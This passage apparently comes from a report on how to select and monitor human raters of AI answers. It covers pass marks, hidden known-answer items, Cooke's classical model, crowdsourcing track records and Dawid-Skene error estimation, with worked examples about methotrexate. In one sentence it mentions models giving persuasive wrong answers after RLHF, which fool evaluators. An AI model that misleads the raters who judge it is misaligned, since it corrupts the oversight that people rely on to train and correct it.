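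This matches raters to topics more closely than a computer science degree would and, unlike Hwang and colleagues' method, doesn't rely on raters to say what they know. But it requires a new test for every topic, which means 200 questions for 20 papers. Mondal and colleagues left each paper's new contributions out of its test because they wanted to see whether raters learned these from the videos. The ideal rater for this study knew the background but not the paper, and the test checked only for knowledge of the background. A rater who had already read the paper would therefore pass, and could then answer the later questions without learning anything from the video.

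Some tasks have answers that reasonable people dispute, so marking each response as only a match or a mismatch may be too crude. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-speaking models, supervisors in each subject prepared the exam tasks. When a candidate's score differed from the reference answer, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This protects candidates who have a good reason for disagreeing, but it takes more of the supervisor's time and makes the result depend partly on one person's opinion, which a test was supposed to avoid.

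### What a stricter test changed

An obvious way to get better raters is to make the test harder. Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) tried this in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, when they recruited people to label the emotions in recorded Thai speech. These raters weren't judging AI answers, but their labels could be checked against the emotion each actor had been assigned when recording the line.

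In the first pilot, applicants watched a short tutorial, then answered ten ordinary questions and a trick question to check that they were paying attention. For the second pilot, Wongpithayadisai and colleagues added three questions in which applicants heard two recordings and chose the one that better expressed an emotion. They also added sound examples to the tutorial and replaced the original questions with easier ones. For the full project, they kept the easier questions but dropped the three comparison questions.

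| Version of the test | Applicants who passed | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Majority label matched the assigned emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 40.1% | 0.379 | 54.9% |
| Second pilot, with comparisons | 23.5% | 0.397 | 60.0% |
| Full project, without comparisons | 55.9% | 0.413 | 59.2% |

The second pilot cut the pass rate by almost half, while agreement barely changed and accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Each pilot used only 350 recordings, so a difference of that size could be chance. The better tutorial might also explain it. The full project is a more informative comparison because it accepted more than twice the share of applicants that the second pilot did, with almost the same accuracy. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues suspect that the comparison questions were too subjective. If so, many of the people who failed the second pilot's test were probably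 no worse at the job than those who passed, and the stricter test mostly made recruitment harder.

The trick question in the full project checked whether applicants had paid attention to the tutorial. An animal sound interrupted the video at a random point, and applicants later had to name the animal. Skill at reading emotions would not help someone who had skipped the video. Testing care separately from skill is useful because an evaluator can warn a careless applicant, while one who lacks skill needs training or a different task.

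### Setting a pass mark

People who design professional exams have methods for setting the pass mark. One of the best known is named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of judges imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, and each judge estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across judges becomes the pass mark.

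Suppose that three pharmacists are setting the pass mark for a test with five AI replies about methotrexate, each of which the candidate must approve or reject:

| Reply | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: take a tablet every day | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Wrong: blood tests are unnecessary | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong: the antibiotic trimethoprim is safe to add | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
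| Correct, but clumsily written | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct, but very short | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Expected score** | **3.75** | **3.30** | **3.45** | **3.50** |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. Nobody can score 3.5, so the evaluator would have to choose 3 or 4, probably 4 if approving dangerous advice is the worse mistake. Rounding would matter less in a longer test. The judges could also repeat the exercise for a borderline expert to separate intermediates from experts.

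This method ties the pass mark to the difficulty of the questions. If the evaluator replaced the daily-tablet reply with one containing a subtler error, the judges' estimates would fall and so would the pass mark. Its weakness is that judges have to imagine a person they have never met, and experts easily forget how hard a question is for everyone else. Panels therefore often discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and estimate again.

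The contrasting-groups method uses real people instead. The evaluator finds one group who are clearly good at the task and another who are not, using some evidence other than the test, and gives the test to both. Suppose that 20 novices and 20 experts take a ten-question test:

| Score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

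A pass mark of 8 would misplace the fewest raters. It would let in four novices and turn away five experts, for a total of nine. A pass mark of 7 would misplace ten, letting in eight novices and turning away two experts. A pass mark of 9 would misplace eleven, letting in one novice and turning away ten experts.

But the two kinds of misplacement may not be equally bad. If letting in a novice does three times as much harm as turning away an expert, the best pass mark rises to 9. If experts are so scarce that losing one is three times as bad as letting in a novice, it falls to 6. This example also assumes equal numbers of novices and experts. An evaluator whose applicants are mostly novices should set a higher mark, because each novice in the table then represents more applicants.

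The contrasting-groups method requires the evaluator to already know who the experts are, usually from their credentials or track record, in order to calibrate the test. The circularity is limited, because the evaluator needs this information only for a small group and can then give the test to thousands of people who have neither credentials nor a track record.

AI evaluators seem to use round numbers instead. OpenAI chose 75%, Meta chose 80%, as did Whitehouse and colleagues, Hazra and colleagues chose 8 out of 10, and Mondal and colleagues chose 7 out of 10. OpenAI and Meta published their figures without explaining them. An 8-out-of-10 rule might be right, as in the example above, but only if the two kinds of misplacement are about equally harmful.

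The same percentage can also mean different things in different tests. On the know-or-guess model used above for GPQA, someone who scores 80% knows 73% of the answers when each question has four options. If the questions only ask for approval or rejection, the same score means knowing 60%. Difficulty matters just as much. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues asked for only five of the ten ordinary questions plus the trick question, and 44% of applicants still failed. A pass mark therefore says little about the people who reached it unless the evaluator also publishes the questions, or at least the pass rate. (A ten-question test is also short enough for luck to move people across the line.)

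### xAI's overnight tests

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested the "AI tutors" it already employed to label and explain data used to train its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider reported the tests and said that layoffs followed. Parashuraman wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the report of layoffs.

According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*, xAI told some tutors to pause their work and complete tests by Friday morning so it could decide their future roles. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* dates the request to Thursday night. Some tests covered subjects such as coding, finance, medicine, safety, and audio and video annotation. Others were specific to Grok, including one on "shitposters and doomscrollers". Some ran on CodeSignal, a platform for assessing technical skills, and others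 were Google Forms.

xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its AI tutoring team on a Friday night. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* gives the date as 12 September. xAI said in an email that it no longer needed most generalist tutors, and it also announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

Entrepreneur says that more than 200 people completed the tests, but Outlook Business says only that more than 200 acknowledged the message with a check-mark emoji and that over 100 replied with questions and concerns. None of these reports explains how xAI marked the tests or says that anyone lost their job because of a low score. The email gave the move from generalists to specialists as the reason for the job cuts, and xAI could have identified many of the specialists from their credentials.

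If the scores did count, the deadline weakened the claim that tests are fair to everyone. A tutor who was asleep, travelling or looking after a child that night would have done worse than an equally skilled colleague who was free. Unless someone was supervising, a tutor could also have asked a chatbot for the answers.

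## The case for hidden questions with known answers

An entrance test only measures how well raters do when they know they are being tested, so evaluators can mix unmarked known-answer items into the ordinary work to measure how well they do on a normal day. A pharmacist who spots a mistaken daily methotrexate dose in a 20-question test might still miss it in the eightieth reply of a long shift, and the evaluator will only find out by putting a reply with a known error at that point in the queue.

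Hidden questions also let evaluators keep checking raters after the initial test. Without later checks, Pang and colleagues would have kept the workers who passed their reading test but did badly afterwards. Evaluators can add a hidden question to whatever a rater is working on that week, so the results can show that someone is reliable on drug doses but not on surgery.

The main cost is paying raters to judge replies whose correct verdicts the evaluator already has. The evaluator also has to find or make enough of these replies.

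### How the procedure works

The obvious way to get known-answer items is to have experts label some of the real work. Al-Henaki, Al-Khalifa and colleagues (2025) did this in *MultiProSE* when hiring people to label the sentiment and emotion of 8,000 Arabic news texts. One of the researchers labelled about 400 texts (5%), and two language specialists reviewed the labels. All three annotators had doctorates, but the researchers still checked their work by hiding 100 of the labelled texts in each round of roughly 2,600. They told annotators about their mistakes and discarded work that scored below 70%. One weakness is that the entrance test had used 100 texts from the same 400, so annotators may have already seen some of the hidden texts.

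In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed planting known errors as a cheaper method. The evaluator starts with a small set of items that people have checked by hand, identifies mistakes raters tend to miss, and has a program insert those mistakes into copies. For example, a correct reply about methotrexate could yield one copy that says "once a day" instead of "once a week" and another that calls blood tests unnecessary. If the original was correct, the evaluator knows the right verdict on each copy because it inserted the error. It also needs to include unaltered replies, or a rater could pass by rejecting everything.

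The next decision is what share of the work should be known-answer items. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform. New workers there took a quiz of ten known-answer items, then saw one more on every page of ten tasks. To count as trusted, they had to answer at least four such items and get 70% right.

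For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues collected 6,257 short arguments on topics such as gambling and vegetarianism. They asked workers on Figure Eight whether they would recommend each one to a friend preparing a speech. At least one in five of each worker's judgements was on a test question. Workers saw an alert when they got one wrong, and anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%, was removed and all their judgements were discarded. Workers could contest a test question they thought was faulty, and the team disabled the faulty ones.

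An evaluator with tiers has a milder option than removing a rater. It could look at the rater's last 30 hidden items, send a warning if the score is below the tier's pass mark, and demote the rater if the next 30 are no better. It would then have to decide whether ratings from the low-scoring period should still count as expert ratings. Toledo and colleagues' rule of discarding all of a rater's work is safer, but it loses the good work that a tired rater did earlier.

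### Amazon's test of visible items

Raters usually don't learn which items were tests. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied what happens if they do, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. In this study, run at Amazon, workers drew a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had between 1 and 14 faces each. The score for a face was the area where the worker's box overlapped the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero.

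The test photographs looked like any others until the worker submitted an answer. The worker then saw the correct boxes beside their own, with a count of missed faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared this with several other ways of improving quality, using separate groups of workers:

| Condition | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pay, no visible items | 73.7% |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1% |
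| Low base pay, with a bonus for each correct box | 59.5% |
| Photographs split into smaller jobs (two versions) | 67.5% and 71.7% |
| Workers add to each other's boxes | 55.6% |
| Visible items at the start only | 75.5% |
| Visible items throughout, one in five | 75.5% |
| The same, with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7% |
| Many visible items at first, then fewer | 75.7% |
| The same, with tiers and consequences | 79.3% |

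In the last version, a banner showed workers their average accuracy and their quality tier. Workers earned bonuses for good scores. A worker who failed a test photograph got another one straight away, and was blocked after three failures in a row if their average was also too low.

None of the methods without visible items beat ordinary pay. Visible items on their own added only about two percentage points, and the version with tiers added nearly four more. It is unclear whether the tiers themselves caused that further gain, because Hettiachchi and colleagues introduced the banner, the bonuses, the extra tests and the blocking together. Blocking alone could have raised the average by removing the worst workers.

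The study also offers some support for testing people continually. Accuracy declined as workers did more photographs, both under ordinary pay and when the visible items came only at the start, but it held steady when the items continued. Overall average accuracy was the same whether the items came only at the start or continued, so continual testing would mostly matter for people who do a lot of work.

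The version with tiers helped most on photographs with many faces, which suggests that it made people more careful. Greater care is useful, but recognising faces doesn't require subject knowledge.

### Easy items and hard items

Toledo and colleagues' study shows how hidden questions can measure care and almost nothing else. Workers had to say whether an argument was for or against a proposal before judging its quality, and the hidden questions were about which side it took. The workers who passed agreed well on the side (average kappa 0.69) but hardly at all on whether the argument was good (0.10). They had evidently read the arguments, but the hidden questions did not test whether they could judge quality.

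In a second task, workers chose the better of two arguments, and the test questions were about quality. But Toledo and colleagues first built these questions from pairs whose earlier scores were at least 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and later from pairs on which at least 90% of workers had agreed. A question that nine in ten workers already get right can't do much to separate good workers from very good ones. Such questions are still a sensible choice for evaluators, because the answers are hard to dispute and removing someone over a debatable item is unfair.

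Test designers describe an item by its difficulty, which is the share of people who get it right, and its discrimination, which is how much better strong candidates do on it than weak ones. Suppose that raters approve or reject two kinds of hidden reply, with these results:

| | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an easy item | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Pass a hard item | 85% | 55% | 30% |
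| Get all of 20 easy items right | 67% | 54% | 36% |
| Get at least 14 of 20 hard items right | 98% | 13% | under 0.1% |

The last two rows assume that each answer is independent of the others. An evaluator that demands a perfect score on the easy items still turns away a third of the experts and lets in more than a third of the novices. With the hard items, a pass mark of 14 separates the experts from almost everyone else.

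Passing one hard item is stronger evidence of expertise than passing one easy item. If a rater is equally likely to belong to any of the three tiers, passing an easy item raises the chance that she is an expert from 33.3% to 33.8%, while passing a hard one raises it to 50%.

Easy items are still worth including because a handful will usually expose someone who clicks at random. That person will get about half of them right, far below even a novice. Hard items are much worse for this purpose, because random clicking still gets about half of them right, which is better than a conscientious novice (30%) and close to an intermediate (55%). An evaluator who used only hard items could promote people who don't read the replies.

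Novices do worse than chance on the hard item because it is designed to fool them, with a fluent wrong answer whose flaw takes subject knowledge to see. For example, a patient who takes methotrexate asks about taking the antibiotic trimethoprim for a bladder infection. The reply gets the weekly methotrexate dose right, mentions blood tests, and says a short course of trimethoprim is fine. A novice sees nothing wrong. An intermediate might check the dose, find it correct and approve. A pharmacist rejects the reply because both drugs interfere with folate, and together they can dangerously suppress the bone marrow.

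If all three tiers pass a hard item only 20% of the time, it doesn't help sort them, and its answer key may well be wrong. A planted error can also be too easy to find if it changes the style of the reply, so the wrong version should match the correct one in length and tone. Models can also produce good candidates, such as the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' models gave after RLHF. An evaluator could try such answers on a few people whose expertise it already trusts and a few novices, then keep the ones on which the two groups differ most. As with the contrasting-groups method, someone has to pick the trusted people first.

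### Cooke's classical model

Analysts in the field of expert elicitation have used questions with known answers to grade experts since long before chatbots. They ask specialists to estimate things that nobody can yet measure, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Roger Cooke's classical model, from his 1991 book, weights each specialist by their answers to seed questions. The analyst knows the true answers to these questions, or soon will, and the specialists don't. Specialists can often tell that a question about the past is a seed, so the seeds are not always hidden.

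For each question, the expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert judges their own uncertainty well. The calibration score measures how well the results fit:

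C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2M × D), where D = Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

M is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share expected there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). D adds up the mismatch over the four bins. It is zero for a perfect match, and an empty bin adds nothing. χ²₃ is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For a well-calibrated expert, 2M × D roughly follows this distribution if the seeds are independent. C is therefore the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

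An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

I = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rⱼₖ)

Here rⱼₖ is the share of question j's plausible range that bin k covers. This range normally runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' numbers and the true value, plus 10% at each end. For percentages, the analyst can use 0 to 100. The more tightly an expert concentrates the probability, the higher I is.

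An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least the cutoff α, and zero otherwise. Analysts usually try several values of α and keep the one that gives the weighted combination of experts the highest C × I.

Suppose two pharmacists, Clara and David, estimate what percentage of patients stop taking each of ten drugs within a year. For simplicity, Clara answers 30, 50 and 70 for every drug, and David answers 40, 50 and 60. Of the ten true values, one is below 30, two are in each ten-point band from 30 to 70, and one is above 70.

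| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| D | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2M × D | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score, C | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score, I | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.46 | 0.002 |

Clara and David have identical middle estimates, and David's ranges are more informative. But six of the ten true values fall outside the ranges he was 90% sure of, so Clara gets over 99% of the weight, or all of it with a cutoff of 0.05.

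The calibration score is a rough measure with only ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that the highest possible score is then 0.83. They describe an expert who would have scored 0.83 if four of her middle estimates had not been exactly right. Exact hits count towards the lower bin, so her score fell to 0.39. They advise against reading much into differences between reasonably well-calibrated experts.

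### Does the weighting work?

Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the teachers did significantly better on both scores when the questions were technical. This is some evidence that the scores measure expertise.

Larger studies have compared weighting experts by their scores with weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). Cooke's score-based weights performed better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies.

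But that comparison used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them, and it scored the results by C × I, which also determines the weights. Both choices favour Cooke's method. Robert Clemen therefore proposed leaving out one seed at a time and predicting it from the others. Cooke's weights performed better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

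Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed at a time is unfair. If an expert got a question badly wrong, leaving that question out raises the expert's weight just when the combination has to predict it. They instead set the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

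This deals with the reuse of seeds but not with the choice of C × I as the measure, which matters a lot here. On the held-out seeds, Cooke's combination had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights, but it won because it was about twice as informative. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could therefore prefer equal weights. Eggstaff and colleagues provide better evidence for Cooke's weights because they compared middle estimates, which did not depend on C × I. The estimate from Cooke's weights was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions came from repeatedly splitting the same limited set of seeds, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

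Critics have also objected that the weights depend on which seeds the analyst chooses. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives one reason why. The calibration formula treats the seeds as independent, but analysts often ask about the same thing in several places. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. If attacks surged worldwide that year, an expert who failed to foresee it would look wrong eight times for one mistake.

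Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions (those with known answers) in each of three studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. The estimates for the real studies depend heavily on how one models the links between seed questions. Correcting for those links did not make any panel acceptable as a whole, but it did change how much weight some individuals received.

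### Raters who state how sure they are

Raters could also give a probability with each verdict, such as "incorrect, 90% sure". Hidden items then show whether their confidence is justified. If a rater is 90% sure on 20 of them and gets 14 right, she is probably overconfident, because someone who is right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. A rater who always says "60% sure" and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not much help, so Cooke's model also scores how informative the probabilities are.

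Cooke's formulas don't transfer directly, because they are for estimates of quantities. Hanea and Nane note that the version for probabilities scores experts differently, needs many more seeds and has seen little use. Some practical lessons still apply. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should have exactly the same format as the real questions, since a couple of studies found that experts who did well on one kind of estimate tended to do worse on another. If a rater will judge whole replies, the hidden items should therefore be whole replies rather than trivia questions about drugs.

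Calleo's point about related seeds also applies here, since twenty hidden replies that all contain the wrong methotrexate dose are little more than one question asked twenty times. An evaluator could also follow Cooke and use weights instead of tiers, so that a rater just below a pass mark counts for slightly less than one just above it.

### When raters recognise the items

Hidden questions measure ordinary work only if raters can't tell which ones they are. An evaluator usually has far fewer known-answer items than ordinary ones and shows each of them to many more people. Checco and colleagues show that raters who pool what they have seen can use this repetition to work out which items are probably tests. In simulations based on records of real crowd work, raters could then neglect much of the ordinary work and still stay above a 70% pass mark.

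Real people behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues had 244 workers sort customer reviews of clothes and shoes, and told some of them which questions were tests. Those workers spent longer on the marked questions, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. Their accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers who were not told. However, they knew that the researchers had supplied the labels, so their situation differed from that of workers who secretly identify the tests themselves.

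The simplest defence is to use more known-answer items so that each appears less often, but this is expensive. In one of Checco and colleagues' examples, raising the share of these items from 4.4% to 12.4% would add about 54% to the cost of the crowd work. Keeping the same raters for longer also helps, because fewer newcomers take the initial tests and the items are repeated less. Showing the least-used items first made no significant difference.

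Evaluators can also look for people who do much better or spend much longer on hidden items than on the rest, though a check on speed will flag some honest raters who are just quick. Checco and colleagues think the ideal solution is to generate a different item each time. Planted errors suit this well, provided they are carefully designed to vary enough that the copies don't look alike. Evaluators who use visible items most need a large supply, since every correction they show a rater reveals another test question.

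## The case for track records

A rater's tier should predict how accurately they will judge the next batch of answers, and the most direct evidence is how accurately they judged earlier batches. If checks show that a nurse got 91% of her verdicts on drug-dosing replies right over six months, an evaluator can use that figure directly, whereas a licence or a 20-question test would only have been a way to predict it.

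A track record also takes the evaluator little extra effort, because raters build it while doing work the evaluator needs anyway. A company might have specialists re-check a sample of replies before training on them, and users might report errors that a rater missed. Results from hidden questions can go into the record too. Evaluators can even learn something from unchecked verdicts by comparing how different raters judged the same answers.

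The record can also correct a bad first placement, which credentials alone would not reveal. Suppose a company puts this nurse in the intermediate tier because she has no pharmacy degree, and puts a pharmacist in the expert tier even though he skims the replies. After a few hundred checked replies, she has judged 91% of them correctly and he has judged 78% correctly, so the company can swap them.

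New raters have no track record, so an evaluator still needs another way to place them at first. A track record is also only good evidence for similar work.

### Acceptance rates, task counts and the Masters label

Crowdsourcing platforms keep the crudest track records. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people who post small tasks decide whether to accept and pay for each worker's submission. Amazon counts each worker's accepted tasks and calculates the percentage accepted, which it calls the approval rate. Anyone posting a task can require workers to meet a minimum for either figure. Amazon also created a "Masters" label for workers who had successfully completed a wide range of tasks over time.

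None of these figures directly measures correctness. A researcher can accept wrong work without noticing, or reject good work without explaining why. The figures also combine every kind of task, so a worker could earn a 99% acceptance rate by copying text from receipts and then use it to qualify for judging medical advice.

A worker's acceptance rate is still somewhat useful for predicting the quality of their work. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, compared 15 groups of about 15 workers each, grouped by how many of their past tasks had been accepted and what percentage that was. One task was to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word document, and another was to rate the sentiment of ten examples. Workers with acceptance rates between 97% and 99% did consistently worse on both tasks than those above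 99%. Fewer than a quarter of them reached Kummerfeld's standard on the first task, compared with 65% of a follow-up group with rates of at least 99% and at least 1,000 accepted tasks.

The number of accepted tasks predicted performance less reliably. Among workers with approval rates above 99%, those with more accepted tasks did better at marking mentions. But the groups that did best also had the most people who returned the task after opening it, so their weaker workers may have dropped out. On the sentiment task, the least and most experienced groups did better than those in between. With only 15 workers in a group, one person shifts the result by about seven percentage points, so this difference could be due to chance. Kummerfeld advises evaluators to drop the requirement or run a trial to find the lowest number that works for their task.

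The requirement also burdens workers. Kummerfeld found that people posting tasks commonly asked for 5,000 accepted tasks. The median worker in a handful of Reddit threads had taken 2.25 months to get there, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. (Kummerfeld's abstract calls this full-time effort, but the calculation assumes half that.) At the platform's median wage of $2.54 an hour, 200 hours would bring in about $500, compared with $1,450 at the US federal minimum wage. A track record is cheap for the evaluator partly because the worker built it by doing badly paid tasks for other people.

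*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) asked American workers on the platform what they thought of these filters. After the researchers removed spam and incomplete responses, 148 of 207 remained. The Masters label was the filter that most respondents (55.9%) called unreasonable. One wrote, "Masters is a dead qual. Hasnt been issued to anyone since 2019." If that is right, an evaluator who requires the label excludes everyone who joined later, however good.

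On average, respondents thought a reasonable minimum acceptance rate was 93.6%, and the median answer was 98%. Some workers on Reddit had objected that a 99% minimum discriminates against newcomers. They have a point, because two rejections put someone with 100 tasks below 99%, while someone with 5,000 tasks can have 50 rejections and still qualify. In addition, 22.4% of respondents said their work had been unfairly rejected because they finished too fast.

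The survey recommends a minimum of 98%, which matches the median response. However, Kummerfeld's workers with rates between 98% and 99% did poorly on both tasks, so an evaluator who follows this advice may give up some quality for fairness. Kummerfeld accepts that a stricter minimum leaves workers more vulnerable to people who reject work unfairly.

### Estimating accuracy when few answers are checked

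A better track record would measure whether the rater was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They were interested in errors in patients' medical records, but evaluators now use the same method on raters.

The method gives each rater a table of error rates. For a rater who tends to be lenient, it might look like this:

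| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 95% | 5% |
| Answer is wrong | 40% | 60% |

If half the answers are correct, this rater's overall accuracy is 77.5%, but the table also shows that she approves two in five wrong answers. An evaluator could trust her rejections more than her approvals. Tables with more categories can show which categories a rater confuses. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a version of the method to an AI system that names the organ in a slide of human tissue. The table was estimated without the true labels, but it still showed the system's main mistakes, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

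To fill in the tables, the evaluator alternates between guessing the true answers and re-estimating the raters. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled by how engaged the people in them appear, followed these steps:

1. Guess the right label for each item from the labels that people gave it, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each person's error rates.
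3. Use the error rates to make better guesses about the right labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the steps have run a set number of times.

Many versions instead stop when the numbers barely change. The guesses in step 3 are usually probabilities. For an answer that several raters have approved or rejected, the probability that it is correct is:

q = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

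Here π is the estimated share of all answers that are correct. A is the probability of these verdicts if the answer is correct, and B is their probability if it is wrong. To find A and B, the evaluator looks up the probability of each rater's verdict in that rater's table and multiplies the probabilities. In step 2, each answer counts as partly correct and partly wrong. An answer with q = 0.8 adds 0.8 to the number of correct answers that a rater has judged and 0.2 to the number of wrong ones.

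Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whether the answer is correct or wrong, and half of all answers are correct. The first rater approves an answer and the other two reject it. The probability of these votes is A = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is correct and B = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is wrong. The probability that the answer is correct is therefore 0.144 / 0.180 = 80%, so the first rater's approval outweighs the two rejections.

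The same result comes from giving each rater a weight equal to their log-odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41. Two raters with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 0.81, and it would take six of them agreeing to outvote the first rater.

A simple majority vote of these three people would be right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the first rater alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* describes a similar pattern in earlier research on visual tasks. Groups did better than their best member when their members were similarly skilled, but worse when skill differed substantially.

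It may seem odd that an evaluator could discover who the best rater is without checking anything. The information comes from who agrees with whom. Suppose the three raters judge 1,000 answers, their mistakes are independent, and the results come out exactly as expected:

| Verdicts | Number of answers | First rater is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 | 324 |
| First rater disagrees with the other two | 180 | 144 |
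| Second rater disagrees with the other two | 240 | 216 |
| Third rater disagrees with the other two | 240 | 216 |

The evaluator can see the number of answers in each row but has to infer the first rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree. The first rater agrees with each of the other two on 58% of answers, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. If rater i has accuracy pᵢ, and cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, then the expected agreement between raters i and j is (1 + cᵢcⱼ) / 2. The three agreement rates give c₁c₂ = 0.16, c₁c₃ = 0.16 and c₂c₃ = 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 0.9.

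The alternating procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", reaches the same result more slowly. The first rater is in the majority on 820 of the 1,000 answers and each of the others on 760, so the starting estimates of their accuracy are 82%, 76% and 76%. With those figures, the two weaker raters still outvote the first. After five more estimates, the first rater's verdict narrowly prevails over the other two, with a 51% probability of being correct. After many more, the accuracies settle at 90%, 60% and 60%.

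Agreement rates alone can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same table, so the evaluator has to assume that the raters are mostly right. Starting from a majority vote makes this assumption implicitly. Two raters are also too few, because they provide only one agreement rate from which to estimate two accuracies.

A small set of checked answers helps with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI models to classify comments in computer code, and used 400 human labels to set the models' starting error tables. Someone evaluating human raters could likewise use a few hundred items with known answers to get a reasonable starting table for each rater, then refine the tables with thousands of unchecked verdicts.

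### When raters share a mistake

The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. That is, once we know whether an answer is correct, learning that one rater misjudged it shouldn't make it more likely that another did.

Suppose instead that the second and third raters paste every reply into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, which is right 60% of the time. They agree on every answer, while the first rater still agrees with each of them on 58%. If raters erred independently, two of them could agree every time only if both were always right or both were always wrong. The method therefore estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the first rater's at 58%. An evaluator using these figures would put the two weakest raters in the top tier and the best rater in the bottom one, and collecting more answers wouldn't help.

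Raters can make the same mistakes without copying each other. If two raters don't know that trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate, both will approve every fluent reply that recommends the combination. The programmers in the 2024 experiment tended to misjudge the same programs, so their agreement made them look more accurate than they were. An evaluator who saw only how closely they agreed, and assumed they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, would have expected their judgements to correlate with correctness at about 0.79. The actual correlation was 0.49.

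The independence assumption is just as questionable when the raters are programs written by AI. *ExeCRE* (2026) runs several such programs on the same inputs, compares their outputs, and uses Dawid and Skene's method to estimate which programs are reliable. It assumes that the programs' results are independent given the true category of each input, but programs written by the same model could easily contain the same bug.

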